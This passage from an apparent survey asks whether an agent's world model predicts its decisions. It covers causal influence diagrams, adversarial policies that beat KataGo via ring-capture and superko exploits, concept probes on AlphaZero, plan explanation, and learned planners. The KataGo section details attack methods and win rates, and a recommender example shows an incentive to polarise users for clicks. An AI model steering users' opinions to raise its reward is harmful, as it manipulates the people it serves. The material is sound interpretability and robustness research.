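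A world model alone does not determine an agent's policy, even though the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a world model and a policy, and the new method finds a world model from a policy and its goals. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so someone who has read only the world model would also need the goal to find the policy.

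The policy in the theorem takes the goal as an input, so an observer can ask how the agent would act under many different goals, and the world model is what all those answers have in common. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, so an observer cannot tell from the model which objective the agent has.

The theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The extraction method produces probabilities of moving from one state to another, which may leave open which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. An engineer would have to do more work to turn them into something like a readable causal graph. Richens and colleagues still see a use for the extracted model in safety, because several proposals for checking an agent's plans need an accurate model of the environment,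 and a capable but opaque agent could supply one.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal graph can reveal more about an agent's decisions than argued so far if we also mark on it the agent's choice and its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls the result a causal influence diagram. The paper shows that if we assume the agent is optimal, we can read some of its incentives from the arrows without seeing its policy.

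One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. In a simplified form, the diagram has three arrows:

- posts → user's opinion
- user's opinion → clicks
- posts → clicks

The designers want the system to suit the user's interests but not to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable, apart from the decision's other effects, would change the agent's expected utility. Such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The path from posts through opinion to clicks meets this condition.

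In an invented example, measured posts leave the user's opinion moderate and earn 5 clicks. Polarising posts make it extreme and earn 9 clicks, but they would earn only 4 if the opinion stayed moderate. The optimal system therefore chooses polarising posts only because they change the user's opinion.

Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the objective so that the system earns utility from the clicks that a separate model predicts, based on the user's original preferences. No arrow then leads from the changed opinion to the utility. In the invented example, polarising posts now score 4 and measured posts 5, so the system chooses the measured ones. The repair works only if the separate model accurately predicts what the user would click on with their original preferences. The problem can return if that model's training data include the effects of earlier posts on opinion.

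The diagrams can also show what an optimal decision will respond to. In another example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, while gender does not affect the grade. The diagram allows the program an incentive to respond to race, even though race is not an input, but no incentive to respond to gender. Removing the high school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race. In a safety setting, designers might want an agent to have an incentive to respond, for instance to its shutdown button.

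Causal influence diagrams can tell people something about an agent's decisions, but they contain more than a world model. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes them as representing an agent's objectives as well as its interaction with the environment. The utility node specifies what the agent values, and the assumption that the agent is optimal replaces a model of how it searches for a decision. A reader who sees only the arrows between posts, opinion and clicks cannot tell whether the system's objective is to increase clicks, reduce them or make the user better informed.

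Both additions can be wrong. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. If designers write "clicks" on the diagram but training has produced a network that pursues something else, the analysis describes a different agent. Real agents also make mistakes, and a poor planner may miss the polarising strategy or adopt it by accident, for no reason the diagram shows. Everitt and colleagues add that the causal links must be known, although these often follow from the designers' choices. Their results also cover only a single decision.

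The arrows also do not show how strong an incentive is. In the warehouse diagram, one path leads from the route through time to the robot's utility, and another leads through collision. The diagram is the same for $w$ = 1,000 and $w$ = 2,000, so a reader cannot predict from it which route the robot will take.

An incentive analysis can also miss side effects, which Everitt and colleagues exclude from their definition. If $w$ is 0, the arrow from collision to utility disappears, and the diagram correctly shows that the robot has no incentive to influence collisions. The robot takes the short route because it is faster, and hits the worker about once in 50 deliveries.

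## Go, chess and planning programs, where the rules and the goal are explicit

An observer has far less to guess about a program that plays Go or chess than about the warehouse robot. The program's world model is the rules of the game, which give exactly one next position for every legal move, and its goal is to win. (MuZero is an exception because it learns its own transition model.) The rules and the goal are public and contain no errors, so the observer starts out knowing both the program's world model and its goal. Only the search and the learned estimates that guide it can make the program's moves hard to understand.

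The rules and the goal determine which player would win from any position if both played perfectly, so anyone who could follow every line of play to its end could work out the best moves from the rules alone. But Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for any person or computer to go through, so a program has to estimate who is winning long before the game is over.

### How tree search combines rules and estimates

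In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. When play stops, the player who controls more of the board wins.

David Wu's KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does. Its neural network produces two estimates for any position. The policy prior is a first guess at the best move, given as a probability for each legal move. The value is the network's estimate of the chance of winning from that position.

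The program improves on these first guesses with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out how it works. Each playout starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet there. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to the tree. When it is the program's turn at position $x$, the walk continues to the next position $c$ with the highest

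$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average value of the positions searched from $c$ onwards, and $\pi(c)$ is the prior for the move that leads to $c$. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ count the positions in the tree from $x$ and from $c$ onwards. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second term, scaled by the constant $\alpha$, is a bonus for rarely tried moves with a high prior. On the opponent's turn, the walk subtracts the bonus and takes the lowest total, because the opponent is trying to beat the program. After the last playout, the program usually plays the most visited move.

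The rules determine which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won if a line reaches the end of the game. Everything else depends on the learned estimates. Training adjusts the prior to match the result of the search and the value estimate to predict the winner, so a mistake in one can spread to the other.

An observer can print the program's whole search tree. A search of 4,096 visits (the usual unit of search) produces a few thousand positions, each with a value from the network. The printout may show that the program chose a move because the positions after it had an average value of 62%, but it can't show why the network gave those positions their values.

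### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested these estimates by training a second program only to beat KataGo. During training, this attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. In a game, it could only place stones or pass. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The attacker remained weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it.

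An early version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by getting KataGo to pass too soon. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. When they trained it again, it learned to lure KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring and then to capture the whole ring. This cyclic attack also works on KataGo without the patch:

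| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it takes over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker played only 50 games at that setting, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable for an attacker that loses to amateurs.

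KataGo had the correct rules throughout these games but misjudged whether the ring would survive. For most of a game it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, until the estimate collapsed, often just one move before the capture. More search helps because some lines then reach the capture, where applying the rules corrects the estimate. But a ring can be doomed many moves before its capture, and even a search of ten million visits often doesn't detect this in time.

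In a forum post that the user luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggested why the network misjudges groups that form a ring. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Wu believes that the network evaluates a group by something like tracing it in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until each path ends. On a ring the paths never end, so the network would count the same eyes and liberties repeatedly. This shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training does little to replace it.

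KataGo's network has an extra output that predicts who will own each point on the board at the end of the game. The program doesn't use this output to choose moves, but Wu used it to investigate the error. In RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu describes adding or removing one connection, eye or liberty at a time and watching the prediction change. The big mistake appeared only when a new connection closed a group into a ring. Wu says his explanation is unproven, but he was able to develop it because part of the evaluation was readable. Nobody could have deduced the weakness from the rules of Go.

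People can also learn to exploit this weakness in KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of a series against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. So a person can predict some of KataGo's worst decisions very well, but this knowledge came from watching it lose, and players who knew only the rules of Go and KataGo's goal would have had no reason to expect those decisions.

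### Retraining and the position in 2026

The KataGo project tried to remove the weakness through training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions with a cyclic attack under way, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained networks defended well against the original attacker, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One won 65% of its games against the network from December 2023 at 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Another attacker won 56% of its games against the stronger network from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

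A different attacker, which does not use a ring, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where KataGo then needs to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position, makes this recapture illegal. KataGo's world model contains the rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, but changing the rule does not change the network's predictions for these positions. Someone who found superko in the world model could therefore reasonably but wrongly expect KataGo's evaluation to take it into account here. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

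Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training attackers and training a defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. The final defender usually beat every attacker it had trained against, but a last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing power, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The rings in different rounds vary in size, location and the stones inside them. To people, these differences are subtle and matter little to the defence, but what the network learned about some rings did not carry over reliably to others.

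The weakness might also have come from the convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches and then combines the results. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which doesn't have this restriction. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the original cyclic attack works on this program too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may seldom explore positions that neither copy plays well.

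KataGo has kept improving. The update log of its public training run lists strong new networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes the release of networks based on transformers. The log includes no test against cyclic attacks, and neither greater strength nor a transformer was enough to protect earlier programs. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

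Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo in July 2026 has little bearing on this. Shin, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, in which KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won that game through quiet territorial play, not by capturing a ring of stones.

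### Reading chess concepts out of AlphaZero

If the rules do not explain the program's estimates, examining the network that produces them might. AlphaZero learned chess entirely from games against itself, with no reward for playing like a human. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether its network nevertheless contains concepts that human players use. The researchers fitted simple formulas, called probes, to calculate a concept's value in a position from the network's internal activity. The probes could predict the values of many human concepts.

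As with the neuron descriptions, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Nor can a probe for a known concept find an unknown one. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead started from AlphaZero's own preferences. For a given position, they compared the line of play that its search preferred with a worse line that it rejected. They assumed that some concept explains the preference and corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations. If $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred and rejected lines, the concept is the vector $v$ that solves

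$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero, so the concept involves as little of the network as possible. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

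Many of the vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept and checked whether it then chose the same moves as the full version in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then compared how well activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games could reproduce each remaining vector, and discarded 27.1% of them as not new enough.

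Four grandmasters tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
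| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each round had 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest of these gains is a single puzzle. Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may not account for the whole gain, because the study had no comparison group that practised without them and the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

One of the concepts combines placing a player's own pieces better with restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle that illustrates it, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move leaves the enemy king slightly exposed, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

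The lesson did not convey another concept, which involves gaining space even when that means losing material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle based on it before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may weigh familiar ideas differently from people, who learn rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early. In their written comments, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

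These results show that people can learn some of what guides an opaque evaluation. But four of the world's best players, who knew the rules and the goal perfectly, still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves in positions the researchers had picked to illustrate what the players had just studied.

### Planners with no learned parts

Classical planners, an older kind of program, don't use neural networks. An engineer lists the facts that can be true, such as "the box is on the shelf", and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. Given a starting state and a goal, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other, guided by estimates that it calculates from the same description.

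Anyone can check a planning program's plan by stepping through it. A robot drives to the shelf because it has to be there to pick up the box, and it picks up the box because it has to be holding the box to deliver it. This explains what each action contributes, but not why the planner produced this plan rather than another that also works. A robot delivering ten boxes one at a time has 3,628,800 possible orders, and many of them may be equally good. It may start with the red box only because that box came first in a list.

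In *Explainable Planning* (2017), Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni discuss the questions people ask about plans, including why the system did not do something else. A contrastive explanation answers that question by comparing the plan with the alternative the person has in mind. The planner takes the alternative as a requirement, finds a plan that includes it, and shows how the two plans differ.

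Suppose the warehouse robot with $w$ = 2,000 takes the long route, and a supervisor asks why it did not take the short one. The planner calculates that the short route would save 30 seconds but add a 2% risk of collision, and that this risk counts as 40 seconds of delay. The supervisor can then see why the long route is better by the robot's values without following the search.

This answer may still puzzle a supervisor who believes that nobody is on the warehouse floor. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) point out that people often have a different model of the task from the machine's. They define an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model, ideally the smallest such set, that makes the machine's plan optimal in that model. Here the robot only needs to tell the supervisor that the chance of a collision on the short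 route is 2%, not zero. It need not mention how long each route takes, because the supervisor already knows.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. For example, a supervisor might think that the short route takes 40 seconds with a 1% chance of a collision. That gives it a score of −60, so the robot's choice of the long route looks right and needs no explanation. If the supervisor then learns that the short route takes only 20 seconds, its score rises to −40 and the robot's choice looks wrong, until the supervisor also learns that the chance of a collision is 2%. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also look for explanations that remain valid whatever else the person learns about the machine's model.

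Model reconciliation requires the machine to know what the person believes, and it treats the machine's model as correct. If the robot has mistaken a pillar for a worker, it will try to correct a supervisor who was right. The explanation would still expose the robot's false belief, and a supervisor who can see the pillar could object.

Neither kind of explanation makes planning easier. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander proved that for standard descriptions of this kind, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. No known method solves them all efficiently, and most researchers expect that none exists.

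A one-page description can define a problem that no person or computer can solve in practice. Nobody can then predict an ideal planner's decision from the model and the goal, even if both are perfectly clear. Checking that a plan works can also be far easier than showing that no better plan exists, which requires ruling out every alternative. A contrastive question, which asks why the planner chose one action rather than another, narrows the task to one alternative, but finding the best plan that includes that alternative is another planning problem and may be just as hard.

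Bylander's result concerns the worst case, and many real planning problems are much easier. Even a very long plan can be easy to predict. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 64 discs takes more than 18 quintillion moves, but a person who knows the pattern can work out any one of them. For problems without such a pattern, practical planners use shortcuts and often return a plan that is good enough rather than the best. Their decisions then depend on the shortcuts as well as on the model and the goal.

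### A search that never tries the long route

The warehouse robot took the short route against its own values when its planner accepted the first route that was fast enough. A biased policy prior can have the same effect, even if the planner keeps searching. Suppose the robot with $w$ = 2,000 uses KataGo's kind of tree search. The short route still scores −60 and the long route −50. But the robot's policy prior was trained in a building without people, where the short route was always best, so it gives the short route a probability of 1 and the long route 0.

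Suppose, for simplicity, that the value estimate for the starting state is −60 and that an untried route starts with the average value found so far. The first playout follows the prior and tries the short route, which scores −60. On the second playout, the short route has a value of −60 plus a positive bonus. The long route also has a value of −60, but its bonus is 0 because it is multiplied by a prior of 0. The search therefore picks the short route again, and does the same on every later playout, so it would not try the long route even in ten million playouts.

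A small positive prior lets the search find the long route eventually. With $\alpha$ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Prior for the long route | Playout that first tries it | Playout at which it becomes the most visited |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10th | 19th |
| 1% | 100th | 199th |
| 0.1% | 1,000th | 1,999th |
| 0 | never | never |

In the 1% case, the first 99 playouts all go to the short route, which reduces its bonus to 0.0985. By then the long route's bonus has grown to 0.0995, so the hundredth playout goes to the long route, which scores −50. All later playouts also go to the long route. But the robot takes the route with the most visits, so with a limit of 150 playouts it would still take the short route, even though the search had found that the long one was better.

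Neural networks rarely give an option a prior probability of exactly zero, but a tight limit on playouts has the same effect. An inspector who had read the world model and knew that $w$ is 2,000 would predict the long route. To predict the robot's decision correctly, the inspector would also need to know the prior and the number of playouts.

A contrastive question, such as why the robot did not take the long route, would expose the problem because the planner would have to evaluate that route, which would show that it is better. The question is obvious when there are only two routes, but a Go player has up to several hundred legal moves, and the questioner has to suspect which one is better.

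### Planners found inside trained networks

A trained network can also contain a plan that people can read, even if nobody built a planner into it. The evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban, like classical planning, is PSPACE-complete.

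In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to play Sokoban by trial and error. They gave it no model of the rules and no search procedure, but it solved more levels when it had extra steps to compute before its first move, which suggested that it was using them to plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside a network of this design. They trained probes to read, for each square of the maze, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The results form a map of arrows that shows the network's planned route. The researchers could watch the network build and revise this map as it computed.

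They then found that they could make the network carry out a different plan by changing its internal activity to represent that plan. This shows that the network uses the information the probes had found. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation. The planning process resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once and considers several possibilities in parallel.

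In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process to the weights of a Sokoban network. Some channels, which are layers of numbers laid out like the maze, each stand for a direction. A high number at a square means the player will push a box in that direction if one is there. Weights between the channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can form.

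The weights that extend a path also encode how each move changes a position, so they contain part of a world model that nobody designed. An observer who knows the channels can see which pushes the network has planned and how it arrived at them. Every position in KataGo's search tree is readable, but the tree provides no comparable explanation of the values that decide its moves.

The analysis of the Sokoban network is still partial, and it took detailed study of a small network that plays one game. Researchers also had the advantage of knowing roughly what a plan would look like and where to find it, because a Sokoban plan is a set of paths on a grid and the network's activity is laid out on the same grid. A plan that involves other people's reactions or an abstract goal such as making a profit has no obvious layout and may be much harder to recognise.

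## Policies learned from a structured world model

The Sokoban networks plan without having been given a world model. Agents such as Dreamer 4 learn from experience simulated by a world model, but they need not run the model to choose an action. If the warehouse robot worked this way, its world model could be fully readable, but its choice of route would depend on what a network had learned in training.

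### How Dreamer trains a policy in imagination

Dreamer 4 belongs to a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. *Dream to Control* (2019) compared the first version with an older agent, PlaNet. Both learn the same world model, but PlaNet uses it to search for a good action at every step, while Dreamer has a policy network that outputs an action directly. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third version, DreamerV3, used a single configuration and outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks.

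Dreamer's world model compresses the agent's observations into a latent state. In training, the policy picks an action in this state, the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and the policy picks again. *DiffDreamer* (2026), which applies the method to drones, explains that DreamerV3's policy and value function learn only from these imagined sequences. According to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the world model stays fixed while they learn. It also does not need to predict images at this stage, so a single graphics processor can run 2,500 imagined sequences in parallel.

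The overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives the two quantities that training tries to make small. In simplified form they are

$$L_{\text{value}} = \sum_t \big(V(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 \qquad L_{\text{policy}} = -\sum_t \big(G_t - V(h_t)\big)\,\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the latent state, $V(h_t)$ is the value function's estimate of the return $G_t$, and $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. The return adds up the imagined rewards and uses the value function to estimate the rewards after them. Minimising $L_{\text{value}}$ moves the estimate towards the return. Minimising $L_{\text{policy}}$ makes an action more likely if the return was higher than the estimate, and less likely if it was lower.

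Suppose the warehouse robot has $w$ = 1,000 and has so far taken the long route, so its value function predicts a return of −50. In 98% of imagined trips on the short route, nothing goes wrong and the return is −20, which is 30 better than predicted. In the other 2%, the robot hits the worker and the return is −1,020, which is 970 worse. The average difference is 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 970 = 10, so training gradually makes the short route more likely. With $w$ = 2,000, each collision is 1,970 worse than predicted, the average difference is −10, and the robot keeps to the long route. In both cases the finished network favors one route, but it need not contain any number that corresponds to the 2% or to $w$.

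Suppose engineers discover that the chance of a collision on the short route is 5% and correct the world model. A robot that plans with $w$ = 1,000 would recalculate the short route's score as −70 and switch to the long one on its next trip. The trained policy would keep taking the short route until someone retrained it. In the meantime, an inspector who read the corrected world model would expect the wrong route, even if they knew $w$.

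The policy still needs the encoder when it acts, as *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. So an error in the estimate of the current state can directly affect the robot's next action, while an error in the forecasts affects it only through training.

### What search contributed to MuZero

Like KataGo, MuZero uses its world model both to choose actions by search and to train its policy to match the search results. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses on and off to see which mattered. They trained each variant ten times on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full system gets 100%.

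| What the variant uses deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| nothing (it looks one step ahead to train the policy) | 46.7% |
| training the policy | 68.5% |
| choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| both | 90.3% |
| both, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

The policy therefore kept most of the benefit of search after the researchers switched search off. Search during the test helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. These results are from 2020 and cover single tasks, most of them deterministic. Hamrick and colleagues asked for similar studies in less predictable settings.

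They also replaced MuZero's learned model with each task's actual simulator, which is a perfectly accurate world model. Across tasks, searching the simulator raised the median score by only about two percentage points over the full system. When they then replaced tree search with a search that tries every action in turn, performance collapsed even with the simulator. This happened because the policy prior no longer kept the search to familiar moves, and the value function was more likely to be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones.

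Search may add little either because the policy is already good or because the learned model is too poor to improve it. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*) examined the learned model in three simple environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. After these changes, planning with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than planning with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

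When He and colleagues restored the policy prior, planning with the learned model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The prior helped partly because it kept the search where the model was accurate. The model had learned from the agent's own behaviour, and its errors were larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to take. Throughout training, MuZero played substantially better with its usual search than with its policy alone, but that search also used the value network.

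This pattern matters for contrastive questions because they are about actions the agent did not take, and MuZero's model is least reliable for those actions. He and colleagues limit their conclusions to models trained the way MuZero's is, but a readable model could have the same weakness if it learned from the agent's own experience. If the warehouse robot has hardly ever taken the long route, even a clearly labelled entry for that route is based on very few trips.

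### Three agents that represent objects

Neither Dreamer nor MuZero has a structured world model. Several recent agents divide the scene into objects and learn a policy from the result. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduces STICA, which trains its policy in imagination, as Dreamer does. Vakhitov and colleagues built COMET, which plans as MuZero does. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) presents DLPWM, which has named fields for some properties of each object.

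| Agent | What it records for each object | What chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| STICA | 16 learned variables with 8 possible values each, none of them named | a policy network |
| COMET | a learned vector with no named fields | a tree search, guided by policy and value networks |
| DLPWM | position, depth, size and transparency, plus a learned vector for appearance | a policy network |

In all three systems, neural networks find the objects, predict what happens to them, predict the reward and estimate value. The claims about interpretability differ. Ferraro and colleagues call the type of scene representation they build on interpretable, but do not say this of the policy. Vakhitov and colleagues say that attention to relevant objects makes decisions more interpretable. Nishimoto and Matsubara make the strongest claim, that a picture of the attention weights in STICA's policy and value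 networks shows "human-interpretable causal influences" on its actions. They define causality as dependence between the network's inputs, not in the sense used in causal inference.

On eight tasks from Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot has to reach a target or press a button among obstacles, STICA scored 12.4 on average and DreamerV3 scored 10.2. DreamerV3 was clearly better on one of the simplest tasks, scoring 19.1 to STICA's 13.6. Nishimoto and Matsubara then removed parts of STICA on two tasks to find the source of the gains. Dividing the world model into objects improved the score only marginally by itself. Most of the improvement came from building the policy and value networks around objects and directing their attention to the relevant ones.

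The attention maps also illustrate how a fact can be in the world model without affecting the agent's value estimates. STICA's value network attended almost exclusively to the target, while its policy also attended somewhat to other objects. Safety Gym has a separate cost for safety failures, but Nishimoto and Matsubara left it out because they were not studying safety. The reward came from approaching and reaching targets, so training put little pressure on the value network to attend to the obstacles. Someone who saw that STICA represents obstacles as separate objects might easily assume that it had learned how bad it is to hit them.

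On two tasks that required comparing simple shapes, COMET learned faster than the other agents and reached higher success rates. It did no better than they did at lifting a cube with a robot arm. Vakhitov and colleagues suspect the encoder caused this. They had trained it on images from random behaviour and then frozen it, and it sometimes put the cube and the background in the same slot, which left the world model with no separate entry for the cube.

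DLPWM's failure is the most informative because its world model was good by the usual measures. On a task where a robot arm has to lift a cube, it reconstructed images and predicted 15 steps ahead about as accurately as DreamerV3. But when Ferraro and colleagues trained policies on its object representations, the arm learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it. DreamerV3, which has no separate representation of the cube, earned more reward.

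To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments of contact between the arm and the object. The object's recorded position, size and appearance began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was merely close. The representation had stopped tracking the object correctly just when the policy relied on it most. They think this drift made learning unstable, but they ran each experiment only twice and did not test a repair, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. They propose giving the policy a running average of each object's representation as well as the current one, to smooth out brief errors.

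A person reading DLPWM's position field could be misled in the same way as the policy. The field has a clear meaning and is accurate for most of an episode, so someone checking randomly chosen frames would probably approve it. The warehouse robot's equivalent would be a record of the worker's position that drifts only when the robot gets close.

### Pong and the enemy's paddle

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. A good player watches the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) shows that trained agents had learned to watch the opponent's paddle instead.

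SCoBots are agents whose decisions a person can follow from start to finish. A SCoBot begins with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties. It then uses fixed formulas to calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In a skiing game, for example, one SCoBot steered right because the skier's horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

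Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and ordinary deep networks on nine Atari games, for 20 million frames each and with three random seeds. The readable SCoBots did about as well as the deep networks or better on every game. The comparison favored SCoBots in one respect, because they received a nearly error-free list of objects from the game's memory. When the researchers added detection errors, object-based agents with a neural network in place of the tree still learned comparable policies on all but one game.

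In Pong, the decision tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's program makes the enemy's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, so the correlation between their heights is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide. During training, an agent that follows the paddle is almost indistinguishable from one that follows the ball. Here is an invented example in which the agent's own paddle is at height 50:

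| Situation | Ball | Enemy's paddle | Agent that follows the ball | Agent that follows the paddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 80 | 79 | moves up | moves up |
| The enemy stands still | 80 | 30 | moves up | moves down |

Delfosse and colleagues tested the finding by making the enemy invisible while it went on playing. The ball was as easy to see as before, but the scores of both the SCoBots and the deep networks fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which shade the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this weakness. For the deep networks, they highlighted the player, the ball and the enemy, as one would hope for an agent that understands the game.

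Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the enemy from the list of objects. SCoBots trained without it could play both the normal game and the version with an invisible enemy, and they won by hitting steep shots that are hard for the enemy to reach. The fix worked because a Pong player doesn't need to know where the opponent is. Removing the worker from the warehouse robot's list of objects would not fix that robot, because it has to know where the worker is.

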